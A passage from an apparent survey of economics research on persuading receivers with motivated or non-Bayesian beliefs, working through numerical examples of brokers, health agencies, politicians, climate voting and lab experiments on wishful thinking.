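If he keeps his money, the quality of the fund doesn't affect him, so he has no reason to distort his belief. If he invests after a recommendation, his belief that the fund is good rises from 27 percent to 73 percent. He then expects to gain 0.46, which exactly offsets the psychological penalty for believing it.

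Unlike the Bayesian, this client loses money. Out of 100 funds, he buys 20 good ones and 54 bad ones, for an average loss of 0.34 per fund. He would have been better off if the broker had told him nothing, because then he would not have invested.

Augias and Barreto extend the example to a whole range of returns. The broker's optimal rating then reveals only whether the return is above a cutoff. Suppose returns are equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 1. For a Bayesian client, the cutoff is −1, because returns between −1 and 1 average zero. He invests half the time. For a wishful client with ρ at 1, the cutoff falls to about −1.5, and he invests 62 percent of the time. Augias and Barreto prove that the cutoff is lower for a wishful client whatever the distribution of returns, as long as he would not invest without a report.

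They suggest that this helps explain why some advisory firms seem to specialize in misconduct and attract biased customers, and why betting companies work so hard at persuasion. Both patterns fit the model, but advisers could also profit from customers who are badly informed or bad at arithmetic.

### Urging caution

A health agency has the opposite problem. Suppose an untreated illness does a patient 1 unit of harm if it is severe and none if it is mild, while treatment does 0.5 units of harm either way. His prior that the illness is severe is 20 percent. A Bayesian patient accepts treatment if he believes the chance of severe illness is at least 50 percent, so the agency can again persuade him 40 percent of the time.

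A wishful patient with ρ at 1 accepts treatment only if

e⁻⁰·⁵ ≥ t × e⁻¹ + (1 − t)

which requires t to be at least 0.62. The agency's chance of success falls to 0.2/0.62, or about 32 percent. Refusing treatment allows him to hope that the illness is mild, and he gives up that pleasure if he accepts.

Fewer treatments can leave the patient better off. The agency's best test identifies every severe case for both Bayesian and wishful patients. It also leads to treatment in 20 mild cases out of 100 when the patient is Bayesian, but in only 12 when he is wishful. The wishful patient's average loss is therefore 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the Bayesian. Because he is harder to persuade, the agency has to give him better information. The agency may still have a good reason to want more people treated, because treating one person can protect others from infection, as Augias and Barreto point out.

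The outcome is much worse if the agency doesn't allow for his bias. A test designed for Bayesians would leave him at 50 percent, and he would refuse treatment every time, including in all 20 severe cases.

Making the disease sound worse may not help much either. Take the preventive treatment described earlier, which lowered the receiver's payoff by 0.5 and prevented four infections in five. The risk of infection was either 10 or 90 percent, and falling ill lowered his payoff by 2. A Bayesian accepts the treatment once he thinks there is a 27 percent chance that the risk is high, while a wishful receiver with ρ at 2 accepts it only at 69 percent. If falling ill lowered the payoff by 4 instead, the Bayesian's threshold would drop to 7 percent, but the wishful receiver's only to 61 percent. This is because a worse illness gives him a stronger motive to believe that he is safe, which partly offsets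 his greater reason to protect himself.

A treatment that prevented every infection would do more. If the loss from falling ill were still 2, the thresholds would fall to 19 and 47 percent. Augias and Barreto explain that someone who has taken a fully effective treatment has nothing left to fear, so he no longer needs to distort his belief. They add that people who wrongly doubt a treatment would be harder to persuade for the same reason. In this example, though, the Bayesian's threshold falls by nearly the same proportion, so most of the improvement comes from the treatment being worth more.

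Health campaigns often fail to persuade people to use cheap preventive care, especially in developing countries, and Augias and Barreto offer wishful thinking as one explanation. Procrastination and distrust of health officials could also explain this. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by asking people how large they think their risk is, as well as observing what they do, since only wishful thinking requires people who refuse care to underestimate their risk.

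### Which choice wishful thinking favors

In Augias and Barreto's general result for two possible actions, the effect of wishful thinking depends on which action could bring the highest payoff and which has the wider gap between its best and worst payoffs. If one action has both features, a wishful receiver chooses it more readily than a Bayesian does. Investing has both in the broker's example, and refusing treatment has both in the agency's, so wishful thinking helps the broker sell a risk and hinders the agency in urging caution.

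The option with the highest payoff may not be the one with the widest gap between its payoffs. Suppose a saver chooses between shares, which pay 3 in a boom and 2 in a slump, and gold, which pays 0 in a boom and 2.5 in a slump. Shares have the highest payoff, but gold has the wider gap. A Bayesian buys shares once the chance of a boom reaches 14 percent. A wishful saver waits until the chance reaches 20 percent if ρ is 1, but buys at 7 percent if ρ is 5.

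The mildly wishful saver can change his beliefs only a little, so he gets the most comfort from changing them where the most is at stake. He gains more hope from adding a percentage point to the chance of a slump when he holds gold than from adding a point to the chance of a boom when he holds shares. The very wishful saver can almost convince himself of whatever he likes, so he chooses the action with the best possible outcome. Someone trying to sell shares to a wishful saver would therefore need to know how strong his bias is, as well as which outcome he would enjoy.

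### When she does not know what he hopes for

The broker may not know which outcome her client would welcome. Some clients may already have bet that the fund's price will fall. To close such a bet, a client has to buy shares in the fund, which earns the broker her usual fee. A client who keeps the bet gains 1 if the fund is bad and loses 1 if it is good, while a client who closes it gets 0.

A Bayesian would buy at 50 percent in either position. But with ρ at 1, a client who hopes the fund is bad will buy only when he thinks it is 73 percent likely to be good, compared with 27 percent for one who hopes to profit from it. The broker has to choose between two ratings:

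- A lenient rating recommends 74 funds out of 100, but only the client who hopes to profit will follow it.
- A strict rating recommends 27 funds, and either client will follow it.

If each kind of client is equally likely, she sells an average of 37 funds out of 100 with the lenient rating and 27 with the strict one. With a Bayesian client, she would sell 40. So wishful thinking can reduce her sales when she doesn't know what her client hopes for.

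If the chance that the client hopes to profit falls below 37 percent, she does better to switch to the strict rating. A client who does hope to profit would then buy 20 good funds and 7 bad ones. He would buy fewer bad funds than his optimism would otherwise lead him to, because she has to allow for the chance that he is a pessimist.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's method works here if we average the broker's payoff over both kinds of client before stretching the string. With many possible kinds, the best test can take a different form. *Censorship as Optimal Persuasion* studies a Bayesian receiver whose type the sender doesn't know, and gives conditions under which the sender should report poor results exactly and combine all results above a cutoff into one message. One sufficient condition is that the types cluster around a single peak without heavy tails. The broker's clients don't meet it, because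 they are of two kinds with thresholds far apart.

### Other biases

In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) extended the method to many other kinds of bias. They describe a receiver by a distortion function, which converts the belief a Bayesian would form from the same evidence into the belief the receiver actually holds. For example, Thaler's reader with λ = 0.3 adds 0.15 to the Bayesian's belief in the state he prefers, up to a maximum of 1.

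The Bayesian posteriors still have to average to the prior, but the receiver's beliefs may now differ from them. For each posterior, the sender works out what the receiver will believe and do, then graphs her payoff and stretches the string as before. To find out whether persuasion is worthwhile, she also has to compare the result with her payoff from sending no message, because a biased receiver may react even to a message that contains no information.

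The table applies this to the biased readers from earlier. In each case the reader's prior for a claim is 20 percent, and he acts on the claim once he believes it is at least 50 percent likely. The wishful reader's payoffs in the two states differ by 1, whatever he does. The last reader moves only 0.6 of the way from his prior to the Bayesian posterior, whatever the news.

| Receiver | Best chance of success if he welcomes the claim | If he dislikes it |
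|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy against comfort, λ = 0.3 | 57% | 31% |
| Unequal weights, 0.6 on bad news | 40% | 28% |
| Wishful thinking, odds multiplied by 2.72 | 74% | 27% |
| Moves 0.6 of the way | 29% | 29% |

All three motivated readers are harder to persuade of something they dislike, but the one who underweights bad news is no easier to persuade of something he welcomes. The last reader has no motive and resists all claims equally. His rule has the same form as the one Hagmann and Loewenstein used for a defensive receiver. If he moved less than 0.375 of the way, even conclusive evidence would leave him below 50 percent, so no single test could persuade him.

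A distortion function can describe a receiver only if his belief after a result does not depend on what else the test might have shown. The receiver in Bénabou and Tirole's model, who knows that he forgets bad news, fails this condition because when he remembers no bad news, his belief depends on how much bad news the test tends to produce. A receiver with correlation neglect, who treats several reports of the same evidence as if they were independent, also fails it.

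Even when the condition holds, the sender may need more elaborate tests. With a Bayesian receiver, she never needs more messages than there are actions. If two messages would each lead him to buy, she can merge them, because his belief after the merged message lies between the other two and he still buys. De Clippel and Zhang show that some biased receivers might buy after either message but not after the merged one. This does not happen if the distortion function turns straight lines into straight lines. Otherwise she may need extra messages, though never more than the number of states. *Inertial Updating* (2023) similarly finds that the form of the best test can change a great deal with the curvature of the receiver's updating rule, while distorting the prior has no such effect.

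A receiver's bias can help or hurt the sender. The best receiver for her believes anything she suggests, and the worst never changes his mind. De Clippel and Zhang prove that no two distortion functions can be ranked across all possible payoffs, as long as each function gives a different belief for every Bayesian posterior. For any such bias, some senders would prefer a Bayesian receiver and others would not.

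A receiver's stubbornness can even help a sender who cares about the truth as well as the receiver's action. For example, a doctor might want patients with a certain disease to take a mild drug, and other patients to take nothing. A patient will take the drug if he thinks he might have the disease, but will demand risky surgery if he is sure. After a test shows conclusively that he has the disease, a stubborn patient might be only 47 percent convinced and take the drug. To keep a Bayesian patient at 47 percent, the doctor would have to give the same result to many people without the disease.

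De Clippel and Zhang find that a customer with a bias against a product may do better on average than an unbiased one. In the broker's example, a client who dislikes the fund and subtracts 15 percentage points from his belief needs a Bayesian posterior of 65 percent to buy. Out of 100 funds, he buys 20 good ones and 11 bad ones, for a total gain of 9, while the Bayesian client breaks even. The wishful patient benefited in the same way from being hard to persuade.

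### One test or several

A Bayesian receiver ends with the same belief whether the evidence arrives all at once or in stages, so the sender gains nothing by spreading it out. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) shows that this is often not true of a biased receiver.

Repetition is one reason. Suppose a client believes there is a 20 percent chance that a fund is good, and moves only a third of the way toward the Bayesian posterior when he sees evidence. After conclusive evidence that the fund is good, he reaches 47 percent and doesn't invest. If the broker presents conclusive evidence again, the client moves a third of the remaining distance, to 64 percent, and invests. The broker therefore needs two tests to persuade him, and they succeed whenever the fund is good.

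The sender may also get a second chance after a bad result. With one rating, the broker can sell 29 funds out of 100 to the client who moves 0.6 of the way. The other 71 are certainly bad, but when the rating does not recommend one of them, he still gives it an 8 percent chance of being good. The broker can then commission a second rating that would recommend every good fund and 2.5 percent of bad ones. A recommendation from this rating is enough to make him invest, so she sells nearly two more funds, all of them bad ones that a Bayesian would already have ruled out.

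Azrieli and Das prove that the sender does better with several tests than with one in a number of standard settings. Their results require a receiver who never completely rules anything out but would eventually accept evidence if the sender repeated it often enough. When there are two actions and the sender always wants the same one, the receiver must meet another condition for the sender to gain in every case. With two states, this condition is that no test can move his belief in the same direction whatever the result. The client who moves part of the way meets all these conditions, but Augias and Barreto's wishful thinker does not, because he accepts conclusive evidence the first time.

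Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, shows that under fairly mild conditions, the biases that make timing irrelevant for every sender are the divisible ones. A bias is divisible if the receiver reaches the same belief whether he processes two pieces of evidence together or one after the other. One example is giving all evidence 0.6 of its proper weight on the logarithmic scale. If a bias is not divisible, then in at least one situation the sender strictly prefers one test to two, or the reverse.

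If a reader gives good news full weight but bad news a weight of only 0.6, his updating is not divisible, meaning that his final belief depends on whether he receives the evidence together or in pieces. In the earlier example, he ended at 64 percent after reading one favorable report and one equally strong unfavorable report separately. If he reads them together, the two reports cancel and he stays at 50 percent. A sender who wants him to be hopeful should therefore release mixed evidence piece by piece, while one who wants to warn him should put it all in one report.

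Kobayashi illustrates the result with Kamenica and Gentzkow's best-known example, in which a prosecutor designs an investigation to persuade a judge to convict. The judge neglects base rates, giving too little weight to his prior. This is an ordinary error rather than a motivated one. Suppose 20 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when he thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent, but takes the square root of his prior odds before updating on new evidence. With one test, the prosecutor can convict 60 percent of defendants, compared with 40 percent before a Bayesian judge.

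The prosecutor can do better by first presenting evidence that proves nothing. The judge's prior odds of guilt are 1 to 4, and he takes their square root when he updates, so they become 1 to 2. When she then presents the real evidence, he takes the square root again, and she can win convictions in 77 percent of cases. If he gave his prior full weight or too much, presenting evidence in two steps would not help her.

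If a wishful thinker remembers the evidence accurately and distorts his belief only when he decides, the timing of messages makes no difference. But if he starts from his already distorted belief each time and distorts it again, his odds grow by a factor of 2.72 with every message, even an empty one. A broker could then persuade him of almost anything by sending enough empty letters. That seems implausible, and it would conflict with Kunda's view that people need some justification for what they believe. A model that works well for one message may therefore predict poorly for a series.

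### Learning how biased he is

These calculations assume that the sender knows the receiver's bias. If she has to guess, some mistakes are much worse than others. An agency whose test leaves a patient just below his threshold gets no treatments, while an agency whose test is slightly too convincing loses only a few. A cautious sender can plan for the most resistant receiver she thinks likely. In the treatment example, if ρ could be anything up to 2, a test that leaves the patient at 73 percent works for every ρ in that range, and the agency succeeds 27 percent of the time. De Clippel and Zhang show that their method also works when the sender is cautious in this way.

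A sender who deals with the same receiver many times can learn how biased he is. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud. Each merchant's belief moves some fixed fraction of the way toward the Bayesian posterior, but the marketplace doesn't know the fraction and sees only whether he checks the order or ships it.

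In one numerical example, the merchant's prior is 25 percent, he acts once his belief reaches 60 percent, and he moves only 0.7 of the way from his prior to the Bayesian posterior. The marketplace should aim for a Bayesian posterior of 75 percent, which succeeds a third of the time. If it aims for 80 percent, it will succeed 31 percent of the time, only 2 points less often. If it aims for 70 percent, he will ignore every warning.

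In Pan and colleagues' method for finding the right figure, the marketplace starts with very convincing warnings and makes them slightly less convincing each time he acts on one. When he ignores a warning, the marketplace goes back to the last one that worked and continues in much smaller steps. The step size goes from 1/2 to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256. The more obvious method is to try the middle of the possible range, see what he does and halve the range each time, but about half of these attempts may fail completely.

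They measure the sender's total loss from having to learn the bias, compared with a sender who knew it from the start. Over T rounds, halving the range keeps this loss within a constant multiple of log T, and their method keeps it within a constant multiple of log log T. If T rises from a thousand to a million, log T doubles, but log log T grows by only about a third. They also prove that no method can beat that rate in general.

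Their receiver has no motive, but a sender facing a wishful thinker would have the same reason to start with convincing messages. Her task would be harder in one respect, because a wishful thinker's distortion changes with the stakes. What she learned from selling him a cheap fund would not apply directly to an expensive one. If Augias and Barreto's model is right, she could still use his choices to estimate ρ and calculate what he would do at other stakes.

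This works only if ρ is stable. Augias and Barreto cite evidence from Engelmann and colleagues that people think wishfully to reduce their anxiety about bad outcomes. If so, ρ might change with how anxious the receiver is. What the sender learns about one receiver may also be of little use when she designs a leaflet for strangers.

A receiver might also realize that the sender is learning from him. In the broker example, a Bayesian who refused to buy until he was 62 percent sure would eventually get a stricter rating and make money from it. Pan and colleagues assume that the receiver does what seems best in each round, which is reasonable for a busy merchant but perhaps less so for a large investor.

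### If the sender can change the result

Commitment may be the hardest assumption to defend. When a fund's rating is unfavorable, the broker would still like to recommend it. If she can, she always will, and the client will learn nothing from her recommendation. His belief will stay at 20 percent, and he will refuse to invest even if he is wishful.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) constructs an equilibrium in which a sender who cannot commit to a test achieves the same outcome as one who can. In this equilibrium, the receiver sees both the test and its result, and he acts on the result just as he would if the sender had committed to the test. The broker has difficulty because her client sees only her recommendation.

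Partial commitment may also be enough. Suppose the client thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the broker can replace an unfavorable rating with a recommendation. The broker can make up for this by commissioning a stricter rating, which recommends one bad fund in six instead of one in four. The client will still think a recommended fund has a 50 percent chance of being good, and she will still sell 40 funds out of 100.

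This stops working if the chance of tampering is too high. Even if the rating never recommended a bad fund, a Bayesian client would refuse to invest once he thought the chance of tampering was above 25 percent. The wishful client would keep investing until he thought it was above 68 percent. The wishful patient would ignore the agency's advice if he thought the chance that it had altered the result was above 15 percent. A health agency that wants to warn people therefore depends much more on its reputation for honesty than a broker with hopeful clients does.

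## One message to many receivers

A broker can tailor a rating to one client, but a politician who publishes a report has to send the same message to people who hope for different things and who may compare their views afterwards.

### Persuading the voter in the middle

Augias and Barreto apply their model of wishful thinking to a politician who wants a majority to approve a proposal. Suppose three committee members vote on a road scheme that has a 20 percent chance of being good. All three want to approve it only if it is good, but they weigh the two possible mistakes differently. Approving a good scheme is worth 0.75 to an enthusiast, 0.5 to a moderate and 0.25 to an objector. Rejecting a bad one is worth 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to them respectively, and a wrong decision is worth nothing. The table shows what each member must believe to vote for the scheme, and what each does believe as a wishful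 thinker with ρ at 2.

| | Enthusiast | Moderate | Objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior needed if he is a Bayesian | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Bayesian posterior needed if he is wishful | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Wishful belief with no report | 53% | 8% | 5% |
| Wishful belief after a favorable report | 82% | 73% | 18% |

The politician needs two votes and already has the enthusiast's, so she designs her report for the moderate. Her best report has the same form as the broker's rating for a Bayesian client. It recommends 40 schemes in 100, including all 20 good ones, so a Bayesian who sees a favorable report thinks the scheme has a 50 percent chance of being good. Wishful thinking doesn't change how often she wins, because the moderate cares equally about both mistakes.

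It does change what the members believe. The enthusiast and the moderate vote for the scheme and talk themselves into thinking it is good, while the objector votes against it and talks himself into thinking it is bad. All three had the same prior and read the same report, but the enthusiast's and the objector's beliefs end up 64 percentage points apart.

Augias and Barreto prove that if preferences are spread evenly around the middle, the evidence that just wins over the median voter also divides wishful voters most. The politician uses no stronger evidence because that would mean recommending fewer schemes, not because she wants to divide voters. If the committee had to be unanimous, she would need to raise a Bayesian's belief to 84 percent, and she would win only 24 times in 100. The enthusiast's and the objector's beliefs would then be about 6 points apart.

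However, the report divides the committee only when it is favorable. In the other 60 cases, everyone learns that the scheme is bad, so they all agree. The average gap is therefore about 25 points with the report and 48 without it.

The result also depends on each voter imagining that he will get his way. Once the committee approves the scheme, the objector has to live with it, so he too would like it to be good. If he took that into account, his belief after the favorable report would be 62 percent, only 20 points below the enthusiast's. The model may therefore describe voters' beliefs better during a campaign than after the vote.

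### When political courage doesn't pay

In *Soothing politics* (Levy 2014), voters' wishful thinking affects what politicians do as well as what voters believe. Voters learn something about a problem but can ignore what they learn if they would rather be hopeful, so politicians who deal with the problem may get no credit. In a 2010 version of the paper, Levy points out, as Bénabou does, that one voter in a large election loses almost nothing by deceiving himself.

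Suppose a pension fund has a 20 percent chance of being in trouble. Voters will get a pension of 100 if the fund is sound and 40 if it is in trouble. A reform would raise the pension from a troubled fund to 70 but lower the pension from a sound one to 90. If the fund is in trouble, voters hear about it, but they can put the news out of their minds.

In a candid equilibrium, politicians reform the fund whenever it needs reform. A voter who has put the news out of his mind sees the reform and works out the reason for it. He expects 70 whether or not he faced the news, so he gains nothing by ignoring it. Since voters know the truth, they support politicians who carry out the reform.

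In a soothing equilibrium, politicians never reform the fund. A voter who faces the news then expects 40. If he puts it out of his mind, nothing reminds him of it, so he goes back to thinking that the chance of trouble is 20 percent and expects 88. This gives him a strong reason to ignore the news. A politician who proposed a reform would lose, because voters would think it would probably cost them money. She might win if they took the proposal itself as proof of trouble, but they may suspect that she has always wanted to cut pensions.

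Both equilibria can exist in the same country with the same pension fund, because good policy gives voters less reason to look away, and politicians gain more from good policy when voters pay attention. Voters are less hopeful on average in the soothing equilibrium. They always expect 88, while voters in the candid equilibrium expect 100 when the fund is sound and 70 when it is not, for an average of 94.

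### Dread and climate policy

*Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (Denter, 2025) models an election in which what a voter wants to believe depends on which policy he expects. Two politicians care only about winning, and both know whether climate change is mild or severe. Each promises either a costly climate policy or none. Each voter receives his own news, and for a majority of voters that news points to the truth. A voter can dismiss his news as noise or treat it as proof, but he can't reverse its meaning.

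If climate change is mild, the policy costs voters 1 and brings no benefit. If it is severe, they lose Δ with the policy and Δ + β without it. Suppose β is 2 and voters initially give severe climate change a 20 percent chance. They will vote for the policy only if they put that chance above 1/(1 + β), or one third. The table shows the future a voter expects after receiving alarming news, depending on how he treats it.

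| Unavoidable loss (Δ) and expected policy | He treats the news as proof | He dismisses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, climate policy | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| 0.5, no policy | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 3, climate policy | −3.0 | −1.4 |
| 3, no policy | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The first row is the only one in which he would rather believe the news. He expects to pay for the policy anyway, and he would like to think the money is doing some good. In the other rows, the news only makes his future look worse.

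When Δ is above 1, voters dismiss alarming news whatever policy they expect. Those who receive it still put the chance that climate change is severe at 20 percent, and those who receive reassuring news become certain that it is mild. Nobody will vote for the policy, so both politicians promise to do nothing, even when they know that climate change is severe. Denter shows that this is the only equilibrium.

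When Δ is 1 or less, there is also an efficient equilibrium. Voters believe their news, whether alarming or reassuring, and expect a climate policy only if it is alarming. Each votes according to their own news, so the majority is right and both politicians promise the right policy. This requires voters to trust politicians to respond to the facts. If voters expect politicians to do nothing whatever the facts are, they are in the second row of the table, and their expectation comes true.

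Having politicians who also care about the public's welfare helps only partly. If β is at least half the value they place on holding office, an efficient equilibrium exists even when Δ is above 1. But the inefficient equilibrium also remains, because a politician whose rival promises no policy would lose the election by promising one, giving up office without getting the policy adopted.

Denter also considers voters who know that some news is fake and can choose how much of the news to believe is fake. When Δ is above 1, they treat all reassuring news as genuine and all alarming news as fake, using the existence of disinformation as an excuse to ignore true reports. The politicians again do nothing.

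Denter concludes that describing climate change as a catastrophe could be counterproductive, because it could destroy the efficient equilibrium. That is a strong conclusion to draw from this model. Δ is above 1 whenever the unavoidable loss is greater than the cost of an unnecessary policy, and such a loss need not be a catastrophe. The basic version also has no penalty for self-deception, so a voter with the slightest reassuring hint becomes certain. Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker, who does face a penalty, would give way to strong enough evidence. Denter offers only preliminary evidence on whether real voters behave as the model predicts.

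### Disagreement or indifference

In Levy's and Denter's models, voters can get bad government even when they don't disagree with each other. In *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability*, Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2021) reach a related conclusion about voters who do disagree. In their model, motivated reasoning makes it harder for voters to hold politicians to account. It causes divergence, in which voters with different preferences come to hold different beliefs, and desensitization, in which voters' beliefs respond less to how well the incumbent performs. The loss of accountability generally comes from desensitization.

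To see why, suppose voters rate a mayor out of ten. An accurate voter would give her a 6 if she works hard and a 4 if she doesn't. Each extra point from the voter who decides the election raises her chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and she is willing to work hard if doing so raises that chance by at least 15 points. With accurate voters, hard work raises her chance by 20 points, so she works hard.

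Now suppose her supporters add 2 to every rating and her opponents subtract 2. The two sides are 4 points apart, but every voter still raises their rating by 2 when she works hard, so she has the same incentive to do it. If voters instead register only half of any change in her performance, hard work raises her chance of winning by only 10 percentage points, and she stops working hard even if all the voters agree about her.

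Little and colleagues also find that motivated reasoning always weakens the link between performance and vote shares, but a weaker link does not necessarily mean less accountability. Suppose that in a town of 100 voters with no partisans, a bad mayor would get 25 votes and a good one 75. If 40 voters always support the mayor, 40 always oppose her and the other 20 split in the same proportions as before, a bad mayor gets 45 votes and a good one 55. Performance now changes 10 votes instead of 50, but a bad mayor still loses and a good one still wins.

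Election results can't easily show whether voters are motivated reasoners. Little and colleagues prove that their model is equivalent to standard models in which voters are Bayesians with different preferences or information. Druckman and McGrath found the same problem in research on attitudes to climate change.

An election is also a message from voters to parties, and parties can misread it. In *Biased learning from elections*, Little, Mack and Pepinsky model a party that wants to believe the electorate shares its views. This party chooses a more extreme platform, which makes the other party more extreme too. If the first party then does badly, it may decide that the election was unfair.

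### Firms and the central bank

A central bank may have to allow for motivated beliefs even if it does not want to mislead anyone. *Central bank communication and stabilization policies under firms' motivated beliefs* (Cornand and dos Santos Ferreira, 2025) models a bank that wants to make households as well off as possible and firms that set prices using both public information and their own. The firms' motive is confidence in their own judgment rather than hope for good news.

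For example, a firm might expect inflation of 2 percent when the bank announces 4. If the two estimates are equally reliable, the firm should use 3 percent. A firm that gives its own estimate three quarters of the weight uses 2.5, so the announcement moves its estimate half as far as it should.

If firms judge their information correctly, the central bank does best to be fully transparent when communication is its only tool, and fully opaque when it can also use policy to stabilize the economy. Cornand and dos Santos Ferreira show that firms' overconfidence can make partial communication best in both cases. In the first case, firms overrate the accuracy of their private information, and in the second, they overrate their ability to process it. These results show what can happen in a simple model of the economy, but they don't establish how much a real central bank should publish.

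### When receivers listen to each other

People also learn from others who have no stake in persuading them. *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs* (Oprea and Yuksel, 2021) reports an experiment in which 220 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, solved ten pattern puzzles from an intelligence test. The 100 participants in the main treatment then each moved a slider to show how likely they thought they were to have scored in the top half of their session. They could change their answer at any time during the next three minutes. Their pay depended on the slider's accuracy at one randomly chosen second, so they had a reason to keep it at what they believed.

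For the first 45 seconds, the participant saw only his own slider. For the next 45, he also saw another participant's slider. He knew they were both in the same half of the ranking, so the other person's belief was evidence about his own rank. Finally, both saw a test result that had a 75% chance of naming the correct half.

People were overconfident from the start. Those in the bottom half put their chance of being in the top half at 59 percent on average. When the members of a pair could see each other's sliders, the more pessimistic one moved an average of 53 percent of the way toward the other, while the more optimistic one moved only 9 percent, which is not distinguishable from zero.

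Suppose one person starts at 50 percent and the other at 80. If they moved equally far toward each other, their average confidence would stay at 65. With the average movements in the experiment, the first rises to 66 and the second falls to 77, so their average rises to almost 72, though neither was trying to persuade the other. Pessimists in the bottom half, where the effect did most harm, became 17 points more confident, compared with 9 points for those in the top half.

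In a control group of 60 who never saw another slider, only 13 percent changed their beliefs in the same period, in no particular direction. For another 60 people, the computer assigned groups at random, so the other person's belief contained no information and nobody had a reason to prefer one group. Seeing the other slider had no systematic effect on them.

A Bayesian might also react more to some beliefs than to others, because a counterpart's confidence could be stronger evidence than a lack of it. Oprea and Yuksel therefore worked out how informative each belief was. Participants gave encouraging beliefs about 2.8 times the weight they deserved (standard error 0.7) and gave discouraging ones almost none. A Bayesian would have done this only if he greatly overestimated how pessimistic people in the bottom half were.

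Confirmation bias seems an unlikely explanation. It should have made people who expected to be in the bottom half pay more attention to discouraging beliefs, and they showed no sign of this, though there were only 16 of them. Some people may also have raised their sliders to avoid looking less clever than their partner. But they had not done so in advance, although they knew their partner would soon see their answer, and 71 percent said afterwards that their partner's beliefs had influenced theirs.

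The same people reacted very differently to the test result. They gave good and bad results equal weight, and roughly the weight that Bayes' rule requires. Oprea and Yuksel suggest that the difference arose because people knew the test was right three times in four, but had to decide for themselves how well a stranger could judge his own intelligence. They could therefore credit a stranger whose belief flattered them and discount one whose belief did not.

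This could help explain why experiments with feedback of known reliability so often find no asymmetry. But it can't be the whole reason, because Eil and Rao did find one, as did Möbius and colleagues. A stranger's opinion also differs from a test result in ways other than its uncertain accuracy, so a better experiment would vary only how much people know about a stranger's past accuracy.

The test result removed most of the extra bias. By the end, people who had seen another slider had changed their beliefs no more, on average, than people who had not seen one. However, the initially pessimistic members of each pair were still about 10 points more confident than expected from the control group (p = 0.03), mainly because of those in the bottom half. Oprea and Yuksel suggest that track records might also help, by giving people less freedom to choose whom to believe.

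In a larger group, a person can hear the same compliment several times. Bolte and Fan (2022) gave people signals about their performance on an intelligence test, some of which came from the same source. People generally underestimated how likely identical signals were to share a source, especially when the signals were flattering. This difference disappeared when the signals had nothing to do with intelligence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance he did well, and then three friends tell him he did. If they all heard it from one person who is right four times in five, he should raise his estimate to 80 percent. If he treats the three reports as independent, he will raise it to more than 98 percent.

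### Can conversation make people more honest with themselves?

Friends usually exchange more than numbers. In *Are Biases Contagious?*, Grunewald, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) let people with the same motive talk to each other. They created the motive themselves because people who already share a bias may also share information or habits of thought.

The participants were 4,316 Americans recruited on Prolific. The first player in each pair could split £5 equally with the second or keep £4 of it. Another £5 was then divided. Half of the second players had the same two options, while the other half had to accept an equal split. Each second player also guessed whether their partner had been selfish, and earned £2.50 if the guess was right.

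The first player did not know which options the second would have, so those options were no evidence of what the first player had done. But a second player who wanted to keep £4 could feel better about it if he thought the first player had done the same. Of the second players who could be selfish themselves, 62 percent thought the first player had been selfish, compared with 42 percent of those who had no choice. The difference of 20 percentage points measures the motivated belief.

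Other second players first had a three-minute online chat with someone who had the same options. Some of them also saw two quotations before they made their decisions, one from an actor who thought the times were selfish and one from a singer who was thankful for the good people around him. The table shows the percentage who thought their first player had been selfish.

| | No choice | Could be selfish | Difference |
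|---|---|---|---|
| No chat, no quotations | 42 | 62 | 20 |
| Chat, no quotations | 37 | 44 | 7 |
| No chat, quotations | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Chat and quotations | 45 − 8 = 37 | 53 | 16 |

The figures in the last row come from the researchers' regression estimates, in which the chat lowered the share by 8 points among people who saw the quotations and had no choice.

Without the quotations, talking to someone with the same motive reduced the bias by more than half (p = 0.04). With the quotations, the bias rose from 10 points to 16, but a rise of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.40). In February 2024, Grunewald and colleagues wrote that communication "aggravates" motivated beliefs when people have seen outside opinions. By May they had changed this to say that it lets such beliefs persist, which fits the evidence better.

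The effect of the chat differed between the two settings, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). The researchers ran all the sessions without quotations before those with quotations, and the participants in the two waves differed somewhat in age and sex. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the estimate, but the waves may have differed in other ways. The results were weaker, and sometimes not significant, when the researchers asked about first players in general rather than about the participant's own partner.

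The quotations did not noticeably change what people wrote to each other, but they may have changed how people responded. When a chat partner said that the first player had probably been selfish, about two thirds of people ended up agreeing, with or without the quotations. When the partner did not say so, about 36 percent of people who had seen the quotations still thought the first player had been selfish, compared with 26 percent of those who had not. Perhaps the actor's remark gave people a reason to keep a convenient belief that their partner did not support. The researchers did not control what the partners wrote, so this explanation is tentative.

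Exchanging beliefs increased the bias in Oprea and Yuksel's experiment and reduced it in the chats without quotations. People with sliders saw only a number, while people in the chats could ask for reasons. The motives also differed. Someone who assumes the worst of a stranger so that he can keep £4 may be embarrassed to say so.

The chat may also have changed what people intended to do with the money. Among people who could be selfish and saw neither a chat nor the quotations, those who thought the first player had been selfish were much more likely to keep the £4. If a chat persuaded someone to share equally, they no longer needed the excuse that the first player had been selfish. To test whether giving reasons is what helps, researchers could let some pairs exchange only their estimates of the first player's behavior and let others discuss them.
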